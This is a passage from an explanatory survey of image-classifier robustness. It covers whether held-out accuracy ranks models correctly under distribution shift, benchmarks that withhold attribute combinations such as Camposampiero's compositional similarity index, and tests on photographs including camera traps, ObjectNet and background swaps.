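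Held-out accuracy may also fail to rank models with nearly equal scores, even when the line fits closely. The line for CIFAR-10 covers a wide range of accuracies because it includes models trained on as little as 1% of the data. D'Amour's 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by only a few tenths of a point, and over such a narrow range, small deviations from the line can determine the order.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. One is Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images and are tested on images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random seeds don't fully explain it.

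Teney and colleagues summarise Mania and Sra's explanation for the line, which is that each image is about as likely to occur in the new data as in the old, and that a less accurate model rarely gets an image right that a more accurate one gets wrong. If the better model gets every image right that the worse one does, it stays at least as accurate however the proportions of those images change.

Neither condition holds for the two Waterbirds classifiers. Birds on unusual backgrounds are ten times as common in the test set as in training, and the bird-only classifier correctly classifies about 216 of the 240 exceptions that the background classifier gets wrong. A shortcut can therefore reverse the ranking when the models rely on it to different degrees and the shift makes the exceptions more common.

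### When higher held-out accuracy means lower accuracy elsewhere

Such reversals also occur in trained networks. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten further seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly all the networks, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one, although the differences at the familiar hospitals were small.

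To see a wider range of models, they also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Among these models, as accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell, so the model with the highest held-out score was not the most accurate at the new hospital. Developers don't usually train models this way, but among ordinarily trained models, accuracy at the new hospital also fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose.

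According to Teney and colleagues, earlier studies missed the falling trends because of how they selected models. When Teney's team kept only the versions with ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the trends disappeared. The points formed a nearly vertical line because the networks had similar held-out scores but very different scores at the new hospital.

They found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, held-out accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy typically peaked at different points in training, so a developer who used held-out accuracy to decide when to stop training would typically have chosen a worse model. Yet the three Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues ranked in the same order by average accuracy and by worst-group accuracy. So even on one dataset, the direction of the relationship can depend on which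 models you compare.

Whether held-out accuracy picks the better model can also depend on the training method. In *Gradient Starvation*, the penalty on large outputs lowered average accuracy on the celebrity portraits but doubled worst-group accuracy, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would have rejected it.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines another possible cause, errors in the data. With the coloured digits in *Gradient Starvation*, for example, colour predicted the labels better than the digits did only because a quarter of the labels were wrong. With correct labels, a classifier that read the digits perfectly would have had higher held-out accuracy than one that used colour.

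### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Many benchmarks show a rising line even though shortcuts can reverse the ranking. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because these benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that would make a shortcut harmful. If grass is a good sign of a cow in both the old and the new photographs, a model that uses grass will do well on both. This would also explain why, on such benchmarks, ordinary training often beats methods designed for robustness.

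This argument risks being circular, because if a rising line is enough to disqualify a benchmark, no benchmark could ever show that held-out accuracy ranks models correctly under a harmful shift. But the argument does limit what we can conclude from the line. The satellite images show that held-out accuracy can be a good guide to accuracy in later years, which is useful to a developer who faces that shift, but not that it would be a good guide if the usual link between object and background broke down.

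An average over the new data can also hide a reversal. Suppose 80% of the new images are ordinary and 20% show unusual combinations:

| Model | Ordinary images | Unusual combinations | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower held-out accuracy | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Higher held-out accuracy | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The model with the higher held-out accuracy is 12 points better overall and 20 points worse on the unusual combinations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically searched widely used benchmarks for such cases and found subsets of images on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the benchmark's out-of-distribution images.

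This kind of search can find mislabeled images or chance patterns as well as real shortcuts. The researchers report that the images in the subsets have a coherent meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Validating on held-out combinations

Instead of held-out examples of familiar combinations, a developer could hold out a whole combination and choose the model that does best on it. Camposampiero and colleagues tried this with simple images whose attributes they knew, mostly artificial ones. For each training run, they used three rules to decide which stage of training to keep:

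- the highest accuracy on a random 10% of the training data
- the highest accuracy on one combination kept out of training
- the highest weighted score, in which the held-out combination counted a tenth as much as the random 10%.

On the test combinations, models chosen by ordinary validation scored an average of 9.26 percentage points below the best accuracy that the same run reached at any time. Models chosen by validation on the held-out combination averaged 9.97 points below it. Choosing by the weighted score did no better than ordinary validation.

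The two main rules differed by 0.7 points, much less than the gap between either rule and the best choice. The best choice is a demanding standard because finding it requires the test results, but a gap of over nine points suggests that better models often existed and neither rule found them. One held-out combination may be too few. A network that fails on red squares may do well on blue circles, so its score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other.

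Koh and colleagues tried choosing models by their accuracy on validation data from a different distribution than the training data. On the WILDS datasets, this gave accuracy on the test distribution that was as good as or better than choosing by in-distribution accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had earlier found the opposite on other datasets. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of sources may explain the difference, because the WILDS datasets tend to have many more sources, such as different cameras, while the others have a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs.

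### When the ranking can be trusted

The held-out ranking is reliable if the groups appear in deployment in about the same proportions as in the dataset and the differences in accuracy are larger than the sampling error. It is also reliable for any other proportions if the higher-scoring model is at least as accurate in every group. A developer can check this by comparing the models' accuracy in each group, if the dataset has group labels and enough images of each group.

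If a group is missing, held-out data can't show which model is better on it. Labelled data from a similar shift may help, for example from a hospital where the developer introduced an earlier version of the system. The developer can plot held-out accuracy against accuracy on that data for many models and look at the pattern. Teney, Oh and colleagues distinguish five, of which an earlier study had found the first four:

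| Pattern, with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis | Likely reason | Does held-out accuracy pick the better model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Yes |
| Vertical line | Underspecification | No, the held-out scores are too similar |
| Flat line at low accuracy | Severe shift | No, all the models do badly |
| No clear trend | Underspecification | No |
| Falling line | Training rewards features that mislead on the new data | No, it picks the worse one |

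If models with higher held-out accuracy also did better on shifted data, that justifies trusting the held-out ranking only for similar shifts and similar models. Models trained with a new method may not follow the trend, and the trend may hold for average accuracy but not for accuracy on unusual combinations. If two models' held-out scores differ by no more than the scores of copies of the same model trained with different seeds, they give little reason to prefer either model.

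## How are tests with deliberately withheld combinations built, and what do they show?

To measure how a classifier does on a missing combination, researchers have to know that it is missing from the training data. This is hard to establish for ordinary photographs, because nobody has labelled every animal and background in a large collection, and a few cows on beaches could go unnoticed. Artificial images avoid the problem because a program draws each one from a list of attribute values. Researchers who want to withhold small blue cubes can search these lists and remove every image that contains one.

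Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets with known attributes, including these four:

| Dataset | Images | Attributes tested, with number of values | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Flat shapes in black and white | shape (3), size (6), horizontal and vertical position (32 each) | 18,432 |
| Shapes3D | Simple solids in a coloured room | colour of floor, wall and object (10 each), size (8), shape (4) | 32,000 |
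| CLEVR | Detailed renderings of solids | shape (3), size (3), material (2), colour (8) | 144 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of objects on a robot arm | colour (6), shape (6), height (3), background colour (3), position on two axes (40 each) | 518,400 |

The MPI3D images are real photographs, but their attributes are known because the researchers controlled the robot arm and the lighting. The other two datasets are I-RAVEN, which has simple shapes from a test of abstract reasoning, and Cars3D, which has rendered cars seen from different angles.

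### How to withhold combinations

Camposampiero and colleagues use a procedure with a setting c, which they call the compositional similarity index. It works as follows:

1. Choose the m attributes that the classifier must recognise, and mark some of the values of each one.
2. List every subset of c + 1 attributes.
3. For each subset, ignore the other attributes and remove every image that has marked values for all the attributes in the subset.
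4. Train the classifier on the remaining images and test it on the removed ones.

The procedure withholds every image with more than c marked values. Each test image then shares at least c values with its most similar training image, and the hardest test images share exactly c.

Suppose the attributes are size, shape and colour, with two values each, and the marked values are "small", "cube" and "blue":

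| Image | Marked values | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red ball | 0 | train | train | train |
| Small red ball | 1 | train | train | test |
| Large red cube | 1 | train | train | test |
| Large blue ball | 1 | train | train | test |
| Small red cube | 2 | train | test | test |
| Small blue ball | 2 | train | test | test |
| Large blue cube | 2 | train | test | test |
| Small blue cube | 3 | test | test | test |

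At c = 2, the procedure withholds only the small blue cube. The classifier has seen a small red cube, which differs only in colour. At c = 1, the procedure withholds every image with two or more marked values, so the classifier never sees "small" and "cube" together, or either of them with "blue". The small blue cube then shares at most one value with any training image. At c = 0, the classifier never sees a small object, a cube or anything blue, so this tests unknown values instead of new combinations. If c equals the number of attributes, the procedure withholds nothing, and this is an ordinary test of familiar combinations.

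In this example, lowering c also leaves fewer images for training. To limit this effect in their experiments, Camposampiero and colleagues marked fewer values when c was lower, aiming to keep about 60% of each dataset for training.

If the attributes combine additively, as in the theory of Mahajan and colleagues, the training images contain enough information to infer the withheld combinations even at c = 1. For example, small blue cube = small red ball + large red cube + large blue ball − 2 × large red ball. A network that fails at c = 1 may therefore be failing for some reason other than missing information.

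### One training run instead of many

An older method tests one pair of attributes at a time. To test size and shape, for example, researchers withhold some combinations of the two and train a network. Each pair needs a new training run, so five attributes take ten runs and six take 15. The procedure above removes the blocks for all the subsets at once, so each network needs only one run per value of c, however many attributes there are.

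The single run has two disadvantages. It removes more data, about 40% of the images, whereas the pairwise tests by Camposampiero and colleagues removed 10% of the combinations. Its one overall score also doesn't identify the pair that caused a failure. Scores were 11.6% lower on average in the single-run tests, but both methods showed the same main differences between kinds of network.

In the pairwise tests, which took more than 3,600 of the training runs, the difficulty depended heavily on the pair. Shape and size were hard to recombine for almost every network on every dataset that has both. On dSprites, where Camposampiero and colleagues tested only this pair, a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) scored 100% on familiar combinations and 0% on new ones. They suggest that this pair may be intrinsically harder because of how shape and size interact.

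### Results at different values of c

In the single-run tests, an answer counts as correct only if the network gets every attribute right. These scores are averages over three runs of ResNet-18 without pretraining. The column for familiar combinations comes from held-out images in the c = 1 experiment.

| Dataset | Familiar combinations | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
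| dSprites | 100% | 0% | 21.4% | 86.7% | 97.9% | – | – |
| I-RAVEN | 100% | 0% | 11.3% | 17.5% | – | – | – |
| Cars3D | 92.9% | 0% | 33.9% | 51.0% | – | – | – |
| Shapes3D | 100% | 0% | 85.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| MPI3D | 99.3% | 0% | 41.6% | 55.6% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CLEVR | 100% | 0% | 24.7% | 45.5% | 71.7% | – | – |

The zeros at c = 0 are unsurprising, because every test image has at least one value that never occurred in training, and ordinary training does not teach a network to output a label that no training image has. The scores for c = 1 and above are more informative, because every value occurred in training and the network could in principle get every image right.

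Accuracy mostly falls as c falls, but on MPI3D, ResNet-18 scores 30 points lower at c = 4 than at c = 3, and most of the other networks show a similar dip. A smaller training set may be part of the reason. Going by the published list of marked values, the procedure withheld about 41% of the images at c = 4, but less than 30% at c = 3 and c = 5. On Shapes3D, by the same calculation, it withheld 38% to 43% at every c from 1 to 4, so the amount of data can't explain much of the drop at c = 1.

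A few networks failed to learn even the training images. For example, ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, scored zero on I-RAVEN at c = 2, but it also scored zero in training, so this result can't show how well it handles new combinations. By contrast, Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, scored over 99% on familiar combinations of I-RAVEN at both settings, but only 28% on new ones at c = 1 and 2% at c = 2.

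The choice of network also matters. These are the scores on new combinations at c = 1:

| Network | dSprites | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 2.0% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 28.4% | 40.1% | 34.3% | 74.5% | 45.9% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet | 9.4% | 5.4% | 11.3% | 65.3% | 24.6% | 16.1% |
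| DenseNet-161 (convolutional) | 36.1% | 6.8% | 40.4% | 78.7% | 57.9% | 28.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | 35.2% | 42.4% | 30.1% | 88.5% | 39.3% | 23.0% |
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 37.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 83.4% | 37.0% | 11.1% |
| A separate network for each attribute | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 96.1% | 70.8% | 54.0% |

None of the standard networks does best on every dataset. DenseNet-161 leads them on MPI3D but gets only 6.8% on I-RAVEN, where ConvNeXt-Base gets 42.4%. Pretraining on ImageNet lowered the score of ResNet-152 on all six datasets. Using a separate network for each attribute gave the best results throughout, at the cost of 300% to 600% more parameters. (Camposampiero and colleagues also propose a cheaper variant, Attribute Invariant Networks.)

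The researchers trained a ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as long on three of the datasets, to see whether it would eventually switch from memorising the images to learning a more general rule. It continued to fit the training data perfectly but did not learn to handle new combinations.

The strict scoring makes some of these results look worse than they are. ResNet-18 gets all six attributes right on 41.6% of the new combinations in MPI3D. If its errors on different attributes were independent, it would get each attribute right about 86% of the time, since 0.86 to the sixth power is about 0.4. But the networks score close to 100% on familiar combinations under the same rule, so strict scoring doesn't explain why they do worse on new ones.

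### Why two papers can report opposite conclusions

According to Camposampiero and colleagues, some earlier papers tested only the equivalent of c = 1, while others withheld a single corner of the data, which corresponds to the highest possible c. Both kinds of paper said they were testing compositional generalisation.

The choice of c can reverse a test's conclusion. On dSprites, a DenseNet-201 scored 36.6% on new combinations at c = 1, 99.3% at c = 2 and almost 100% at c = 3. A researcher who tested only c = 3 could accurately report that the network recombined familiar attributes almost perfectly, while one who tested only c = 1 could accurately report that it failed on nearly two-thirds of new combinations.

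One reason for the difference is that a network can learn two attributes as a single unit. At c = 2, for example, it has seen small red cubes, so it can learn "small cube" as a unit and recognise a small blue cube by combining that unit with "blue". At c = 1, it has never seen a small cube of any colour, so it can't have learned the unit. A good score at c = 2 therefore doesn't show that the network has learned size and shape separately.

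The task can also differ between papers. Camposampiero and colleagues got much better results on MPI3D than Schott and colleagues had in an earlier study. The earlier team had networks estimate attributes as numbers instead of choosing labels, but they also used different models and image processing, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

With only two attributes, c = 1 is the only setting that tests new combinations, but researchers can still vary how many combinations the network sees in training. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) did this with objects and viewpoints in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They asked, for example, whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

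One of their datasets, iLab-2M, contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. The researchers used six kinds of vehicle and six viewing angles, which make a grid of 36 combinations. They withheld six, one from each row and column, and trained networks on various numbers of the other 30. Every training set had 70,000 images, so one with 18 combinations had about 3,900 images of each, while one with all 30 would have about 2,300. They also ran the experiment on rendered street scenes with five car models, and on handwritten digits in different positions and sizes.

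Madan and colleagues found that training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on the withheld ones, even with fewer images of each training combination. They kept the test combinations fixed, so easier test images can't explain the improvement. To check whether the extra training views helped only because some were close to the test views, they started with the closest views and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy still rose. Uselis and colleagues later found the same improvement with coloured digits, but their test combinations changed along with the training set, so easier test images could have contributed.

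The same change slightly reduced accuracy on familiar combinations, because the images of each vehicle became more varied. A developer who compared training sets by accuracy on held-out images of familiar combinations might therefore choose the less varied set, which does worse on new combinations.

Held-out accuracy could also mislead a developer about the network's design. Madan and colleagues compared one network that learned to identify both the object and the viewpoint with two separate networks, one for each task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did much better on new ones. A pair of small separate networks still beat a shared network with eight times as many neurons, so size doesn't explain the difference.

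To find out why, Madan and colleagues measured how specialised each neuron was. A neuron useful for recognising Thunderbirds should respond more to Thunderbirds than to other cars (selectivity) and respond about equally from every angle (invariance). On a scale from 0 to 1, they define

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest response − lowest response),

where a is the neuron's average response to its preferred car and b is its average response to the others. The highest and lowest responses are those to the preferred car across viewing angles. The specialisation score is the square root of selectivity times invariance. If a neuron's response to Thunderbirds averages 0.9 and ranges from 0.8 to 1, and its response to other cars averages 0.1, then selectivity, invariance and specialisation are all 0.8. A neuron that responds fully to Thunderbirds from the front and not at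 all from the side has an invariance of zero, so its specialisation is also zero.

Specialisation and accuracy on new combinations both rose with the number of training combinations, and both were higher in the separate networks. This fits the idea that specialised neurons help, but the researchers did not change specialisation directly, so both could be effects of the more varied training data.

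### Unfamiliar sequences of familiar steps

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) tests combinations of actions instead of attributes. Each task gives the model a grid of coloured objects and a list of transformations, such as "rotate, then move up", and the model must produce the resulting grid. Order matters, because rotating an object and then cropping it may give a different result from cropping it and then rotating it.

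The researchers trained four kinds of transformer, each with about a million parameters, on 100,000 examples per experiment. They counted an answer as correct only if every cell of the grid was right. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best:

| Training | Test | Familiar sequences | New sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformations and some pairs | New pairs | 16.5–81.0% | 0.0–0.1% |
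| Some pairs only | New pairs | 17.8–79.0% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Single transformations and some pairs | Sequences of three | 29.4–84.1% | 4.0–8.3% |

The models had seen every transformation before, but they almost never completed a new pair correctly. Sometimes a model carried out a transformation from training instead of the one in the instructions, such as moving an object right instead of up. In other cases it seemed to have learned a pair as one unit and couldn't separate the two transformations to build a longer sequence. This resembles the network that learns "small cube" as a whole.

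These results are harder to interpret than those for attributes because some models also scored low on the familiar sequences they were trained on. But the best model got about 80% of familiar pairs right, so failure to learn the training tasks can't explain a score of 0.1% on new ones. Strict scoring can't explain it either, because in a separate experiment, models that learned a fixed sequence on grids with one or two objects still got 79% to 90% of grids with three or four objects right.

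Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues report that more examples, longer training and larger models did not help much. They trained all these models from scratch, so the results don't show how well a large pretrained model would do.

### What do artificial images tell us about photographs?

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues expect that a model that can't combine familiar parts in a simple, controlled setting is unlikely to do so in real scenes, which are noisier and less structured. But real scenes are also more varied. A network that sees only a few shapes in one artificial room can memorise whole combinations, whereas a large photo collection shows each object in many settings. In experiments by Madan and colleagues, this kind of variety improved accuracy on new combinations. A network could therefore fail on an artificial dataset and still do well after training on more varied photographs.

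Results on real images suggest that the failures are not limited to computer graphics. Madan and colleagues found the same effects on photographs of toy vehicles as on rendered cars. On the MPI3D photographs, ResNet-18 scored 41.6% at c = 1, within the range of its scores on the artificial datasets.

Camposampiero and colleagues also made MPI3D more like an ordinary dataset by removing the labels for two attributes and altering two labels at random in 10% of the training images. A ResNet-50 then scored 0% at c = 0, 38% at c = 1, 58% at c = 2 and 75% at c = 3. The pattern therefore holds despite some labelling errors and unlabelled attributes, although both datasets show isolated objects in controlled settings.

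The tests are harsher than ordinary use in that they withhold combinations of extreme values for ordered attributes such as size and position. The marked values are always at the end of the list, so the withheld images show, for example, the largest objects at the far edge of the picture. A network might do better on a missing combination in the middle of the range, where it could interpolate between familiar ones.

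The tests are easier in another respect. All the permitted combinations are about equally common in the training images, so the data has few of the strong correlations that encourage shortcuts, such as the one between cows and grass. A high score on an artificial test therefore does not guarantee that a network trained on ordinary photographs will recognise a cow on a beach.

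## What do tests on photographs show?

Researchers can't easily withhold combinations from training when they use ordinary photographs, but they can choose test images that show objects without their usual surroundings and see how much accuracy falls. The drop in accuracy measures reliance on the surroundings only if the new images aren't harder for some other reason, such as clutter, wrong labels or rough editing.

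### Familiar animals, new cameras

A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave in one place to photograph passing animals. Heat or movement triggers it, so nobody chooses the shot, and the background changes little between pictures. Beery and colleagues assembled 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, each labelled as empty or as showing one of 15 kinds of animal. They kept to one region so that the animals and plants would be similar at every camera.

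They trained a network on ten of the cameras and tested it on nine others, keeping the last one for validation. To measure accuracy at the familiar cameras, they trained on pictures from even-numbered days and tested on pictures from odd-numbered days. Splitting the data at a single date would have added seasonal changes in the vegetation and the mix of animals. The network was Inception-v3, pretrained on ImageNet, and it had these error rates on pictures with an animal in them:

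| What the network saw | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points | 2.2 |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points | 2.4 |
| Cropped, best picture of each sequence | 5.5% | 12.1% | 6.5 points | 2.2 |

The cameras take pictures in sequences of up to five, and in the last row of the table, a sequence counts as correct if the network gets any picture in it right.

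Cropping halves the gap in percentage points, but the network still makes more than twice as many errors at new cameras as at familiar ones, so the wider scenery can't be the only cause. A crop still contains a little background and keeps the lighting, which varies because some cameras use infrared and others a white flash. Animals may also appear in unfamiliar poses. In one example, the network labelled a bobcat in such a pose as a raccoon.

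The mix of animals was similar at the familiar and new cameras, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Using four times as many training pictures from the same cameras raised accuracy on cropped pictures at new cameras only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expect that many more cameras would narrow the gap.

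Some of the pictures are hard for anyone to classify. The biologists who labelled them could flip through a sequence to spot a camouflaged animal, but the network was usually given one picture at a time. Beery and colleagues say it is unclear how well a person would do under the same conditions. Hard pictures raise the error rate at every camera, but they widen the gap between familiar and new cameras only if they are more common at the new ones.

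Moving to new cameras reduced models' ability to locate animals less than their ability to name them. For models that draw a box around each animal, mean average precision on single pictures fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident detection in each sequence of pictures, it was about 85% at both.

WILDS, Koh and colleagues' collection of ten datasets, includes a larger version of this test, with 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras. Other datasets in WILDS replace the cameras with hospitals, users or regions. Some of these tests use sources absent from training, some change only the proportion of data from each source, and some do both. In the satellite dataset, for example, models identify how people use a piece of land. The test images come from the same regions as the training images, but from later years. Accuracy was 55.3%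 in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. This gap combines any effect of the training data with differences in how hard the regions are to classify.

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift substantially lowered performance. They describe several that they left out because the shift did not, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from new locations. WILDS therefore shows that such losses occur in many fields, but it can't show how common they are.

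### ObjectNet and the effect of cropping

For ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk used a mobile app to photograph everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The set has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 are also ImageNet classes. It is only for testing, and its licence forbids fine-tuning models on it. The models that Barbu and colleagues tested scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

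Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argued that part of this drop came from how the photographs are labelled and had little to do with unusual views. An ObjectNet photograph often shows several objects but has a label for only one, whereas an ImageNet photograph usually shows one object. If a teapot stands on a table and the label is "teapot", the answer "table" counts as wrong. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet images of the 113 shared classes and ran six networks on the cropped images.

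Cropping gave scores 10 to 15 points higher than those Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole images. When Borji ran the same code on both versions, cropping raised scores by 20 to 30 points. The second comparison is fairer, but its whole-image scores are lower than the original ones, possibly because Borji didn't average predictions over altered copies of each image. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Even adding 25 points to the best original result would have left it below the scores on ImageNet.

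The scores are higher today, but the gap remains. Janouskova and colleagues tested three newer models in 2025, using an automatic detector to find the object:

| Model | ImageNet, whole image | ObjectNet, whole image | ObjectNet, cropped | ObjectNet, cropped using the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-Tiny | 82.4% | 25.7% | 39.3% | 44.8% |
| EVA-02 Large | 90.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% | 69.0% |
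| SigLIP2 | 82.1% | 60.7% | 59.4% | – |

The best result without the label was 65.8%, from a version of SigLIP2 that combined the whole image with a crop. In the last column, the detector received the correct label and looked for that object. A classifier in use wouldn't have the label, but the column shows how much of the loss comes from not knowing which object the label refers to, or where it is. For EVA-02, the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet is 32.6 points on whole images and 20.5 points when both sets are cropped this way.

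ObjectNet varies viewpoint, rotation and background together, so the remaining 20 points can't be attributed to any one cause. Some of the improvement from cropping may come from making the object larger rather than from removing a misleading background. Classifiers are usually tested on the middle of each image, wherever the object is. This crop alone raised ConvNeXt's score from 25.7% to 37.5%, nearly as much as cropping to the detected object did.

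Accuracy can also fall when nobody deliberately changes the surroundings. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set, collected by repeating the original ImageNet process. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 82.4% on the original to 71.0% on the new set, and EVA-02's fell from 90.1% to 82.6%. A gap of 7 to 11 points between two datasets is therefore weak evidence that a classifier struggles with unusual combinations.

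Label errors matter as much. ConvNeXt scored 93.1% on the ImageNet validation images for which earlier label corrections agree, although these images may also be easier. If one dataset has fewer label errors than the other, the comparison can shift by several percentage points in either direction.

Borji also looked at ObjectNet images and found many that were hard for people to recognise. The same images tended to be easy or hard for both people and models. Borji calls this analysis qualitative and somewhat anecdotal, so it gives little idea of how many of the models' errors people would also make.

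### Swapping the backgrounds

Editing a photograph allows researchers to keep the object and its viewpoint fixed and change only what is behind it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with nine broad classes from ImageNet, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They cut out the objects with a segmentation program, removed badly cut test images by hand, and pasted the objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. These are the results for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on the nine classes:

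| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The middle row controls for the editing. A bird on another bird's background has the same rough edges as a bird on a vehicle's background, but the background still suggests the right class. For the network trained on ImageNet, accuracy falls by 19.9 points between the first row and the last. The editing and the loss of the original background account for 13.9 of those points, and the background's class accounts for 6.0. Without the middle row, the effect of the background's class would have looked three times as large. For the other network, the background's class accounts for 14.3 of 20.7 points.

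Across all the networks tested, the gap between the last two rows was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. To try to explain this difference, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on 144 narrower classes, which reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and on more images of the same kind, which barely changed it.

The control may hide part of the effect because the class "bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes. A water bird in front of a forest from another bird's photo counts as having a matching background, even though this is the kind of mismatch that matters for recognising cows on beaches.

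Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class. This test is much harder to pass than a random swap, because a single misleading background is enough to count an object as failed. The most misleading insect background fooled the classifier on 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

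Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of the images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. But removing an object can leave a gap that reveals something about its size. The shape of the gap probably helped, since a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on images with the objects removed.

### Does a stranger background do more harm?

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, treated the mismatch as a matter of degree. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used software under human supervision to fill the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They measured the distance between two classes by comparing the directions of the weight vectors that a classifier's final layer uses for them, and averaged the result over ten classifiers. By this measure, hens are close to other birds and holsters are close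 to weapons.

They then tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models. Every model became less accurate as the object's class grew more distant from the background's original class. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest. All the images in this comparison are composites, so editing doesn't explain the drop unless distant objects are also harder to paste in convincingly.

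Bersch and colleagues found that the decline remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for the particular object and background. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, it also remained after they adjusted for visible edges around the object. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate unusual pairings from ones that look wrong for other reasons, such as mismatched lighting.

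The result also depends on the distance measure. Distances based on WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, or on CLIP's text embeddings gave curves of a different shape. Classifiers that use backgrounds may give similar weights to two classes because they share a background. If so, the distance between weights partly measures how familiar the background is for the object, which would help explain why that distance predicts errors.

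Most of the average decline came from natural scenes. On some backgrounds, more often ones with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the distance increased. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

The researchers also looked inside a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines them into one answer. In most of the additional errors at greater distances, few patches showed evidence of the object. In others, many patches favoured the right class, but the final answer was still wrong. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the network's top five. A rule that sometimes switched to the second choice, based partly on how compactly its patches were grouped, corrected 4,277 such errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy on the 75,000 composites rose by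 5.7 percentage points. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the rule's settings on the same images. Still, some failures seem to occur after the network has found the object.

### Photographs sorted by context

Researchers can label the surroundings in ordinary photographs instead of editing the images. *NICO++* (2022) labels the same contexts for every class, such as grass, water, dim light or winter, and groups them into clusters for location, background and time. In one test, classifiers trained on some clusters and had to recognise the same classes in the others. They generally did better when one cluster was new than when two were.

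The comparison includes a network trained on other photographs from the test contexts. If both networks do badly, the photographs are hard, but if only the network trained without the test contexts does badly, the shift is the cause. ObjectNet lacks this check because its licence forbids training on its photographs.

MetaShift, by Liang and Zou, also sorts real photographs by context, meaning what else is in the picture. A developer could use it to train a classifier on cats in some surroundings and test it on cats in others. In *MetaCoCo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) considered such collections too small for testing few-shot classification, in which a model learns a new class from a handful of examples. They built a set of 175,637 images with 100 classes and 155 contexts. A model might train on dogs in autumn and then have to learn cats in autumn. Existing methods did much worse under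 this kind of shift, but the test changes the classes as well as the contexts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of new combinations.

CounterAnimal comes closer to the cow on the beach. It has photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist, sorted into common and rare backgrounds. In the 2025 tests by Janouskova and colleagues, these were the scores:

| Model and input | Common backgrounds | Rare backgrounds | Gap |
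|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, whole image | 87.3% | 71.6% | 15.6 points |
| ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, cropped | 89.2% | 77.6% | 11.5 points |
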